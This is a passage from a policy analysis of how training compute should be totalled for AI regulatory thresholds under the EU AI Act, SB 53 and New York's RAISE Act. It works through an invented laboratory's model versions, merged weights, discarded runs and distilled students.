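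The boundary affects deadlines as well as compute. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Clifford Chance sees an argument that this grace period also covers the provider's later changes to them. The European Commission accepts in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that the grace period may still apply to a "release" happening now. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before the cutoff, so further versions from the same pre-training run could benefit. This gives developers a reason to keep building on an old base, at least until the grace period ends.

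### Whether the versions' compute adds up

If all versions are one model, their compute seems to belong in one total. The Act applies the 10^25 presumption to the cumulative compute used to train "a general-purpose AI model". The laboratory used 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just over 10^25, to train what the Commission regards as a single model. The provider's duty to track compute throughout the lifecycle fits this reading, since the lifecycle includes every version.

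The purpose of the threshold supports the path sum instead. Under the European Commission's test, compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities. The assistant's further training contributed nothing to the reasoning model, and none of the laboratory's models is the product of all 10.2 × 10^24 operations. A defender of the family sum could take the broad definition literally and reply that "the model" has the capabilities of all its versions together. But a user runs one version at a time, which makes that reply hard to reconcile with a presumption about high-impact capabilities.

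In the Service Desk's FAQ, the European Commission says that, for now, it treats "every model version descended from the same large pre-training run" by one provider as the same model. It says it does this for legal certainty, because developers make many small changes after release and sometimes larger ones, and nobody yet knows where to draw a good line between relevant and irrelevant changes. The answer concerns which duties and deadlines apply to a release. Neither it nor the Commission's separate FAQ on the guidelines specifies whether to add together the compute of parallel versions.

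Under the European Commission's FAQ on the public summaries of training content, several versions of a model can share a summary if its content is identical for all of them. If versions of a model already on the market used different data, the provider publishes separate summaries, each covering only the added data and referring back to the original. A compute record could work the same way, with one entry for the base model and an addition for each version. Regulators could then calculate either the path sum or the family sum from the same entries.

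According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects them to intensify after August 2026. It plans to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. Providers could therefore learn the Commission's view privately, case by case, long before a court has to interpret the Act.

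Until then, the literal reading is strong enough that a provider in the laboratory's position would be unwise to rely on the path sum alone. It could notify the European Commission on the basis of 10.2 × 10^24 and argue in the same notification that no version matches the most advanced models. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by only 2 per cent.

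Measurement error makes such a close case even harder to judge. With the 30 per cent margin that the guidelines allow, a reported path sum of 9.6 × 10^24 could mean a true figure from 6.7 to 12.5 × 10^24. The gap between the path sum and the family sum is much smaller than that range, but it grows as the family adds models. Ten more branches the size of the reasoning model's would raise the family sum to 22.2 × 10^24, while the path sum for each new model would remain at 9.6 × 10^24.

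### Other rules for families

California's SB 53 counts the compute for any material modification that the developer later makes to "a preceding foundation model". This wording describes training a model and then modifying it, which fits the path sum more naturally than the family sum, because the law does not define all descendants of one run as a single model. Still, "any" later modification could include work on a sibling, and the text does not mention branches. The choice between the two sums would matter to a laboratory ten times as large in every respect. Its reasoning model would have a path sum of 0.96 × 10^26 operations, below California's threshold, and a family sum of 1.02 × 10^26, above it.

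In its issue brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, assumes a separate count for each variant of a model. It proposes that when several variants of one foundation model each exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information.

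This rule reduces the number of reports without changing the number of operations in each total. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations, the invented laboratory would not have to report any of its models, because neither the assistant nor the reasoning model exceeds that figure on its own path. If both did, the laboratory would only have to report the better one.

Much then depends on what "best" means. The Frontier Model Forum would accept public or private benchmarks, the developer's overall judgement, or other criteria that the rule specifies. The variant with the highest average score is not necessarily the most dangerous, because a reasoning model might be better at mathematics while a weaker variant refuses fewer harmful requests. The Forum would let developers decide whether to report on other variants of special interest, such as widely used ones. A regulator could instead define "best"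 itself, separately for each risk it cares about, and still keep most of the saving.

The length of the reporting period also matters, because a developer might release several versions within six months, and people could use a risky one for much of that time before a report was due. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess its risks continuously. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions in the model's lifecycle.

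Regulating model families or developers, an idea Casper and colleagues mention but do not develop, would avoid choosing a best variant. A rule for families would have to set a boundary around each one. The large pre-training run is a convenient starting point, since such runs are rare and a developer knows when each one began. A developer-wide rule needs no such boundary, but it would cover unrelated models and indicate little about what any of them can do. Under either approach, regulators could still use the path sum to decide whether any model in the group is capable enough to trigger duties. A family's boundary is less clear when a developer combines weights from two pre-training runs, because the resulting model has two starting points.

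### Merged, averaged and reused weights

Merging makes a new model by calculating with existing weights instead of training them. In the simplest version, the developer takes two checkpoints with the same architecture and averages each pair of matching weights:

new weight = a × assistant's weight + (1 − a) × reasoning model's weight

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the assistant contributes. Merging 200 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10^11 operations, because each parameter needs two multiplications and one addition. The laboratory's models use more than that to process two tokens. The merged model may combine skills from both models or lose some of each, so the developer has to test it.

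Almost all the compute behind a merged model is therefore inherited. The European Commission's rule on reused weights counts this inherited compute and also covers weight averaging. The April 2025 draft applied the same principle to a model that combines several smaller ones as a mixture of experts.

The guidelines do not specify how to count compute when the merged models share an ancestor. Adding the assistant's path to the reasoning model's gives 9.0 + 9.6 = 18.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts the base twice. Counting each ancestor once gives 8.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

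| Count | Calculation | Total, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, path | 8.4 + 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Reasoning model, path | 8.4 + 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Family before the merger | 8.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Merged model, base counted twice | 9.0 + 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Merged model, each ancestor counted once | 8.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 | 10.2 |

Counting the base once is the better reading. The laboratory performed the pre-training run once, the merged model learned from it once, and nobody performed the extra 8.4 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission's test of contribution to capabilities also suggests listing the computations involved, and the base appears on that list once.

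When a laboratory averages checkpoints from a single run, adding up their compute counts some of the training more than once. Suppose the laboratory averaged the weights it had after 6 trillion tokens with those it had after 7 trillion. The first checkpoint took 7.2 × 10^24 operations and the second took 8.4 × 10^24, which includes the operations for the first. Adding the two totals would give 15.6 × 10^24 and put the base model over the European threshold, although the whole run took only 8.4 × 10^24. Averaging more checkpoints would inflate the sum further without any extra training.

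Counting the base model's compute twice instead of once would not change the classification of the merged assistant and reasoning model, because both totals exceed 10^25. It would change other calculations, such as the amount of compute another firm can use before it takes on a provider's duties. That limit is about a third of the original model's compute, so double counting would raise it from 3.4 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^24.

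The merged model's distinct-ancestor sum equals the family sum only because the merger draws on every branch in the family. If the laboratory trained a third branch with 0.5 × 10^24 operations and left it out of the merger, the family sum would rise to 10.7 × 10^24 while the merged model's sum stayed at 10.2 × 10^24. Even a regulator who rejects the family sum would therefore find the merged model above the threshold, although both of its parents were below it and the merger itself used only 6 × 10^11 operations.

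A model trained from an older model's weights can inherit the older model's compute. Suppose the laboratory used its base as the starting point for a second pre-training run of the same size. Under the guidelines, this large new run would begin a new model, but the compute that trained the old weights would still count, for a total of 16.8 × 10^24. This is some evidence that the Commission means cumulative compute to follow a model's ancestry, and it slightly weakens the case for the family sum.

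Partial copying is harder to count. If the laboratory took a tenth of the base model's layers and built a new network around them, the literal rule would seem to add all of the base's 8.4 × 10^24 operations, because those layers were trained as part of the whole network. Counting only a tenth of those operations would give a lower total, but nobody can show that a tenth of the layers holds a tenth of the ability. The full figure is safer for a threshold that leads to closer examination, and the provider can use test results to argue that the new model is less capable than its total would lead one to expect.

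### Products that combine several models

A company can also combine models without changing their weights. The laboratory might sell one chat service that sends easy questions to the assistant and hard ones to the reasoning model. The Frontier Model Forum would treat the parts of such a service as separate models unless the developer had trained them together, at least partially. Its example is a chat model with a separate safety filter. The developer would report each model's compute separately, if it had to report at all. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result as a whole, the Forum counts it as one model and includes all the compute.

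It is unclear how this test applies to a plain merger, because the averaged network is a single set of weights that nobody has trained as a whole. A short period of further training would remove the doubt. The European Commission's rule for merged weights applies even without that training, because it depends on where the weights came from.

Casper and colleagues object to counting only end-to-end training and would count everything upstream of the final system. Under their approach, the chat service's total would include at least the 10.2 × 10^24 operations behind its two models. The Forum would count the models separately, at 9.0 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 operations, although a customer might not notice any difference between the two-model service and a single model with both sets of skills.

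The AI Act distinguishes models from systems and applies its compute threshold to models. This distinction has a limited effect on the laboratory's chat service, because the Commission already regards the assistant and the reasoning model as versions of one model, with a single compute total. A safety filter with its own pre-training run would be a different model, so the laboratory could add it to the service without adding its compute to that total.

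## Parallel, failed and exploratory runs

Developers also do a lot of training that never becomes part of a released model. For the invented laboratory, adding the discarded branch of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would raise the reasoning model's total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 11.1 × 10^24 and put it over the European threshold. The lineage graph does not settle whether to count the branch, because no released model descends from it.

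### How three standards treat these runs

Before a large run, developers try out ideas on small models. They also run hyperparameter sweeps, repeating a short run with different settings, such as the size of each weight update, to find a good combination. When chips or network links fail during a large run, the developer has to go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. A developer may also try a new direction from a checkpoint and abandon that branch if the results are poor, or start several full runs in parallel and either keep the best-scoring one or combine their weights.

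The table shows whether each standard counts compute from parallel, failed and exploratory runs. "Probably" marks an inference from a standard's general principle, since none of the three mentions every kind of run. The activations in the table are a model's intermediate results, which developers sometimes compute twice to save memory.

| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
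|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial runs | Probably not | No, if only people learned from them | Yes, if part of the project |
| Hyperparameter sweeps | Probably not | No, if only people learned from them | Yes |
| Abandoned branches | No | No, if only people learned from them | Yes |
| Work lost to faults | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Parallel runs, best one kept | Probably only the best | Unclear | Yes, all of them |
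| Parallel runs, weights combined | Yes, if joint training follows | Yes, all of them | Yes, all of them |
| Recomputed activations | No | No | Yes |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | Probably, if it trains the model | Yes for training, no for tests | No |

The Frontier Model Forum leaves discarded branches out of its compute count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues also recommend ignoring them, because they see such experiments as contributing to the field's general progress, much like the earlier research that every new model draws on. This comparison is weaker when a laboratory keeps its results secret, because then only its own models benefit.

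The European Commission decides whether to count a computation by how it affected the model. It exempts compute that improves capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Its April 2025 draft relied partly on timing and excluded work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping, smaller test runs and hyperparameter tuning. The final guidelines don't mention these activities. Most of these activities probably still fall outside the count, but a provider now has to explain what it used the results for.

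The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The laboratory's discarded branch therefore creates no duties of its own, but its compute could still count towards a model the laboratory releases.

Casper and colleagues would count everything upstream of the final model, including steps it could in theory have done without. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that helps several later models. Their approach also requires deciding which models a discarded branch belongs to. If the branch was a failed attempt at the reasoning model, adding it to that model's total makes some sense. Adding it to the assistant's total as well would raise that total from 9.0 to 10.5 × 10^24 and put the assistant over the threshold because of work on a different product.

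### Lost work and recomputation

Faults usually have little effect on the compute total. If the laboratory saved a checkpoint every three hours during its 20-day run, an average fault would lose an hour and a half of work, or about 0.03 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten faults would waste about 3 per cent of the run's compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, so a developer following its principles could ignore losses of this size.

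Recomputation can make a much larger difference. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass for every token, which raises the count from about six operations per parameter to eight. Training the laboratory's base model would then take 11.2 × 10^24 operations instead of 8.4 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would count the extra operations, so the base model alone would exceed 10^25.

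The case for leaving recomputation out of the count is strong. A laboratory with more memory could train the same model without it, which is essentially the reason the Frontier Model Forum gives. Developers would also have little room to cheat, because a regulator can check the 6 × P × D figure against the number of parameters and tokens.

A developer that estimates compute from its hardware has to be more careful about recomputation. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a cluster processes per second relative to its theoretical maximum. This measure already excludes recomputation. If the developer instead measures how many operations the chips perform, it has to subtract the repeated ones.

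### Ten runs and a hundred samples

The exemption for human lessons fits poorly with another part of the EU guidelines. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training text and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to get those 10. Suppose the laboratory had launched ten versions of its reasoning run, each using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and released the one with the highest score. It would likewise have needed all ten to find the best. Added to the other 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, all ten runs bring the total to 20.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while the released run alone brings it to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

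The Commission counts the rejected samples even though the ten selected samples would have been just as useful if the developer had generated no others. The laboratory is therefore unlikely to succeed in excluding its other runs by arguing that the winning run would have produced the same model on its own.

A better objection is that the nine losing runs only taught the engineers which model to release. That describes a sweep on small models well, because people study the results and then choose the settings for a new run. The objection is less convincing when the winning run produces the released model, and it fails if software makes the choice. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes automated experiments in which a short piece of code compares each valid trial with the best so far and keeps or discards it, without any human having to learn from the results.

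The Commission also exempts failed experiments in generating data, but only if the developer discards the results. Here the laboratory keeps one of the ten, so all ten runs probably count under the wording of the guidelines.

As a measure of capability, however, 20.4 × 10^24 is much too high. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. When runs differ only in their random starting conditions, a standard deviation may be a very small difference in ability. The best model is unlikely to be as capable as one trained with all of that compute in a single run.

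Selection becomes more powerful when a developer repeats it. The laboratory could split the reasoning run into four stages of 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, train ten copies at each stage, and start the next stage from the best copy. It would again perform 12.0 × 10^24 operations, only 1.2 × 10^24 of them on the copies it kept. But each stage would build on the gains from the previous one, so the selection would be part of the training method. A good rule would count every copy in this case, but only the winner if the developer selects just once, at the end. The Commission could make this clear by adding an example to its annex.

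### How much compute goes into experiments

Estimates for OpenAI suggest that experiments and other research take far more compute than final training runs. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It based this on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion.

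Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced up to early 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining all the low values gives about $130 million, and all the high ones about $1.2 billion. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter. In another article, Epoch AI calls estimates based on these spending projections "quite uncertain".

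*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of its research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu also studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the operations behind each released model and converted them into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilisation. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to measure the uncertainty.

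MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent. These figures measure spending. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending. The remaining spending also includes data generation and models that the companies never released, so failed experiments don't account for all of it.

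*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using the training logs for Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final runs took less than 4 per cent of the chip time. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, debugging and failed runs almost 14 per cent, and the remaining 11 per cent went to safety analyses and to ablation studies, which test how much each part of a design contributes.

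| Developer or project | Share for final runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Estimated spending |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | Disclosed total, estimated final runs |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | Disclosed total, estimated final runs |
| Moshi | Less than 4% | Chip time from logs |
| BLOOM, an open language model | 31% | Compute for part of the project |
| OLMo, a family of open language models | About two thirds | Environmental impact |
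| Latest OLMo generation | 18% | Compute |

López-Rauhut and colleagues took the figures for BLOOM and OLMo from earlier studies. They attribute Moshi's low share partly to Kyutai being a new organisation that built everything from scratch. The shares vary too much to support a standard multiplier for converting final-run compute into project compute.

### Whether experiments belong in the total

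This variation is the best argument against including experiments in a capability threshold. In the Moshi project, total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the fairly standard language model, but about 40 times for the more novel main model. A more experienced team might have built the same model with fewer failures. Counting all compute would then give the less experienced team's model a higher total, even though the two models would be equally capable.

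Moshi would also look surprisingly large if the whole project were counted. López-Rauhut and colleagues report that the project used 372 chip-years. At the H100's peak speed and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the European threshold for systemic risk. The final runs account for less than 0.24 × 10^24 FLOP of that total.

Experiments improve the final model because a well-tuned run makes better use of its compute. But the value of what a developer learns has no fixed relation to the compute the experiments used, and a competitor may learn the same thing from a published paper. If good research makes a model unusually capable for its compute, the European Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk even though it is below the threshold.

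A regulator that counted experiments would also need a higher threshold to cover roughly the same models. If final runs use a tenth of research compute, counting everything makes a typical total ten times larger, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24. Casper and colleagues take no position on how high thresholds should be.

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned about gaming. A developer could call a branch "discarded" after using it to write training text for the released model, or after copying some of its weights. A truly abandoned branch offers much less scope for gaming, because the developer loses the trained weights and keeps only what it learned. They also propose itemised reports that an auditor can check, which would help catch false labels even if discarded branches stayed out of the total. The laboratory would list its 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP branch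 and state what happened to its weights and outputs.

Keeping such records takes resources. In the automated experiments in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, a system that logged every decision produced a complete record. Without it, 43 of the 50 trials, all of them failures, would have left no record. That proportion may not be typical, because the paper used two sets of trials chosen to cover different failure rates.

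Regulators could also require paperwork only for large runs. Excluding the language model, for which Kyutai shared only totals, 13 per cent of Moshi's runs used 89 per cent of the chip time. Of its 1,472 failed runs, only four used more than a chip-year. Erben and colleagues instead propose that developers need not track operations in detail if together they make up less than 20 per cent of training compute. This could leave out compute that determines whether a model crosses the threshold. The laboratory's discarded branch equals about 16 per cent of the reasoning model's 9.6 × 10^24, which is enough to push the model over.

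Counting experiments towards a threshold could also discourage research. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds already favour methods that need little compute, even over methods that could prove valuable later. If failed runs counted too, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer ablation studies, and would then understand its own model less well. Detailed reports may also contain sensitive information, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. These drawbacks are reasons to keep large discarded runs on record but leave them out of the threshold total.

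### Work done only to reduce risks

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, provided the work doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Without this exemption, a developer near a threshold could lower its total by doing less safety work.

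The European Commission excludes diagnostic work, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. But refusal training counts under the EU guidelines because it changes the weights. On this point, Casper and colleagues would count less than the Commission does.

If safety work is exempt, developers could present ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety techniques at all, because many of them also improve capabilities and the two effects are hard to separate. Their advice seems right for training, where the exemption would often reduce the count only slightly. For example, if refusal training made up a sixth of the assistant's further training, excluding it would lower the assistant's total only from 9.0 × 10^24 to 8.9 × 10^24.

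An exemption for tests is easier to justify, because a test doesn't change the model. But if a developer later trains the model on answers it gave during tests, those answers are training data, and the compute used to generate them should count.

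## Generated datasets and distillation

A student model can learn from a teacher without receiving any of its weights. In the invented laboratory, the student learns partly from the reasoning model's dataset of 1 trillion tokens. A lineage graph that records only copied weights would show the student with no parents. The student's compute total depends on whether the counting rule also treats training data as a link between models.

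### Three costs behind one dataset

A teacher model's written solution to a mathematics problem reflects what the teacher learned in training. A developer can store millions of such solutions and train a student model to predict their tokens, which makes the student better at producing similar solutions. Some developers also give the student the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These "soft labels" carry more information than the text because they include the other tokens that the teacher rated almost as likely.

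Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in training on generated data: training the model that writes the data, running that model to write it, and training the new model on it. For the student, these take 9.6, 0.4 and 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on text written by people involves only the last.

The first two amounts of compute are easy to confuse because both involve the teacher, but here one is 24 times the other. The laboratory trained the reasoning model as a product and would have done so even without a student, whereas it ran the model for a trillion tokens only to get the dataset.

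Generating data can also take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training would have left out more than 99 per cent of that compute.

### What the EU guidelines count

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. The European Commission applies this to data that is not publicly accessible. The provider must count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it discarded.

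The student's total for the 10^25 test is therefore (0.72 + 0.4) × 10^24 = 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the laboratory discarded any tokens the student did not use. Under the narrower count for the 10^23 threshold, the total is probably 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP. On either count, the student is a general-purpose model well below the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

The provider may leave out three related kinds of compute:

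- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

The exemptions for parent and auxiliary models apply even if the parent or auxiliary is the model being assessed, as when a developer trains a model on its own best answers. They can hardly remove the compute that produced the model's existing weights, since the guidelines always include compute that directly updates parameters. The most sensible reading is that the provider doesn't count that compute a second time when the model also serves as its own teacher.

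When one model is distilled into a related model, the rules on weights and data both apply. Suppose the laboratory had used the reasoning model's dataset in the assistant's further training. The assistant's total would be 9.4 × 10^24, made up of 8.4 × 10^24 for the base, 0.6 × 10^24 for further training and 0.4 × 10^24 for generating the data. The 1.2 × 10^24 used to turn the base into the reasoning model would not count, because the assistant received only that model's text. If the rule also counted the reasoning model's additional training, the total would be 10.6 × 10^24, with the shared base counted once.

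The exemption for auxiliary models covers their training but does not mention their use. When a reward model scores an answer, its forward passes help improve the main model, so the guidelines' general rule probably includes them. Erben and colleagues would also count only the inference of a teacher or preference model whose weights stay fixed. But they would count the training of both models when two train against each other, because each model's progress depends on the other's current state. The guidelines make no exception for this case.

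### From the draft to the final text

Casper and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft guidelines supported counting teacher models. The consultation draft of April 2025 does not expressly say this. It counts activities that form part of a model's training or feed directly into it, and gives data generation as an example, but it does not mention teachers, parent models or distillation. Treating a teacher's training as an activity that feeds into the student's would strain the word "directly". The draft's separate rule on existing models covers only combined or reused parameters.

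| Computation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private data | Counts | Counts |
| Generating samples that the developer rejects | Named as a difficulty for estimates | Counts |
| Generating public data | No separate rule | Exempt |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Training an auxiliary model | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Generating data with another company's model | Reasonable, documented estimates allowed | No special rule; general 30 per cent margin |

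The final text settled a question the draft had left open. The European Commission exempts public data on the grounds that it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". Its annex gives no reason for exempting parent models.

There are practical reasons to leave teachers out. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, which used 17 models to create data for preference training. Many were closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute. Even with complete records, nobody can reliably tell how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to the quality of the data. Erben and colleagues belonged to the expert pool that advised the Commission on the guidelines, and the final treatment of teachers matches their recommendation. Their advice may have influenced the change, although the Commission doesn't say so in the guidelines.

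The Commission did not follow the advice of Erben and colleagues, who would exclude the compute used to generate any reusable dataset because a developer can store the data and train many models on it. They would count generation compute only when the output depends on the current state of the model in training, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting the compute used to generate synthetic data in general.

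They also argue that the count should not favour a company that buys generated data over one that generates its own. The guidelines formally treat the two alike, because the compute used to generate private data counts whoever generated it, but the buyer may have to guess how much was used. Suppose an outside firm bought the laboratory's trillion tokens to train the same student and knew only that the teacher had between 100 and 400 billion parameters. It would estimate between 0.2 and 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP for generation, and between 0.92 and 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The upper total is 36 per cent above the correct one. The firm also could not know how many samples the laboratory had rejected before the sale.

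### Rules that count the teacher

A count that leaves out the teacher's compute can greatly understate the compute behind a model. Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek's V3 excludes the compute used to train R1, one of its teachers. They call this the distillation loophole and criticise the Frontier Model Forum's principles for allowing it. Under their approach, the student's total would be at least (9.6 + 0.4 + 0.72) × 10^24 = 10.72 × 10^24 FLOP.

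Under their exemption for free, open resources, the laboratory would count only the generation and the student's training, or 1.12 × 10^24, if another developer had published the reasoning model's weights. If that developer had published the dataset, the student's total would be 0.72 × 10^24. The exemption would not apply if the laboratory itself had released the weights or dataset shortly before the project.

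Paid access falls between these cases. Casper and colleagues count purchases and would let a developer estimate the compute behind its queries to an outside model, partly from the market price of compute. They do not specify whether a developer that buys answers must also count the compute used to train the outside model. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer could stay below a single threshold by switching between machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes none.

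New York's original RAISE Act instead covered some distilled models without adding the teacher's operations to the student's. According to the New York State Senate's text, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from such a model also qualified if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The cost floor would have excluded many small students. At the speed and utilisation used for the laboratory's other runs, the invented student needs about 400,000 H100 chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, this costs $0.6 million to $1.2 million, which is below the floor, so the clause would not have covered the student even if its teacher had been a frontier model. A student that cost ten times as much would have exceeded the floor.

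The clause had weaknesses too. The New York State Senate's definition of distillation required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a developer could dispute until somebody tested both models. The clause also excluded a model distilled from a distilled model, because it required the teacher model itself to have passed the compute and cost thresholds.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the revised act on 27 March 2026, with the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test removed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not mention generated data or teacher models. According to Cooley, the legislature copied it almost word for word from California's SB 53. The definition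 lists what the count must include but does not exclude everything else, so a regulator could still argue for counting the compute used for generated data and teacher models, although the removal of the clause weakens that argument.

The broadest rule would add up every computation in a model's causal history. It would include the training of any model that generated some of the training data, the training of that model's teachers, and so on. In the lineage graph, each generated dataset would become a node, with an arrow from the model that generated it and arrows to every model trained on it. Each ancestor would count once. For the student, this again gives at least 10.72 × 10^24 FLOP, and more if the reasoning model was also trained on other models' text.

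Such a rule needs a stopping point. One option is a safe harbour that exempts developers from further tracing if they start from random weights and use only data that provably existed before a fixed date, such as September 2021. It would be of little use to a developer that wants its model to know about recent events. Anyone using newer web pages would have to find out which models had generated them, and a single page generated by a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would put the new model over the European threshold. The EU's exemption for public data avoids this problem.

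| Rule | Student's total, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, reusable dataset | 0.72 |
| EU guidelines, public dataset | 0.72 |
| EU guidelines, private dataset, 10^25 test | 1.12 |
| Casper and colleagues, another developer's open teacher | 1.12 |
| Casper and colleagues, the laboratory's private teacher | At least 10.72 |
| Whole causal history | At least 10.72 |

### How much ability the student gains

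The case for counting the teacher model's compute depends on how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student. On narrow tasks, a small amount of training on generated data can make a large difference. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. Until then, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data raised its score from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. With similar methods, a 125-million-parameter model scored 63 per cent.

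The 2 per cent appears to cover only the small model's additional training, not generating the data or training the model that produced it. The experiment is also several years old and measured a skill that the training data targeted. Erben and colleagues caution that small models seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. They cite 2025 work by Hsiao and Dutta suggesting that reasoning improves across a wider range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters. A student's size and training therefore limit what it can learn from a teacher.

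The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B, a large open model, is a different case because its developers used other models' answers to refine a model that was already capable. They gave prompts to several outside models and their own, and had another capable model grade the answers. They then trained Tülu to favour the better answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues report an average test score of 61.2 with this method, against 58.2 after ordinary fine-tuning alone.

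This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model. That figure includes training and calculating the original model's probabilities for the answers, but not running the outside models or the grader. Under the framework of Erben and colleagues, the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades would not count because they form a reusable dataset. The compute for the probabilities would count because they are useful only for training this particular model.

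These two examples do not show how much ability a student gains from a given amount of its teacher's compute. One shows a gain of 23 percentage points on a single test, the other a gain of 3 points on an average of many tests, and neither isolates the effect of the teacher's training. A more useful experiment would train the same student with and without the teacher's data, then measure how much extra ordinary training the student without the data needed to catch up. The compute used for that extra training would be a reasonable estimate of the teacher's contribution. The estimate would probably differ between skills, and measuring it for every new model would be expensive.

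### A student over the threshold with a teacher below it

Counting the teacher's compute brings the student's total to 10.72 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The teacher, a reasoning model, has only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the threshold. The student has one twenty-fifth of the teacher's parameters and is very likely the weaker model overall, so the rule would impose the heavier duties on the wrong model.

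The rule would put any student of a teacher above 10^25 operations over the threshold, even if the student had learned very little. The laboratory's merged model, with 10.2 × 10^24, could write 2 billion tokens for a model with 100 million parameters. The small model's own training would take about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, but its total would still be over 10^25. The problem is therefore not confined to totals near the threshold, where a defender of the rule could reply that any threshold produces odd results. A defender could also reply that the student with a total of 10.72 × 10^24 operations really does depend on that compute. That student also learned from other text and might outperform its teacher on some tasks.

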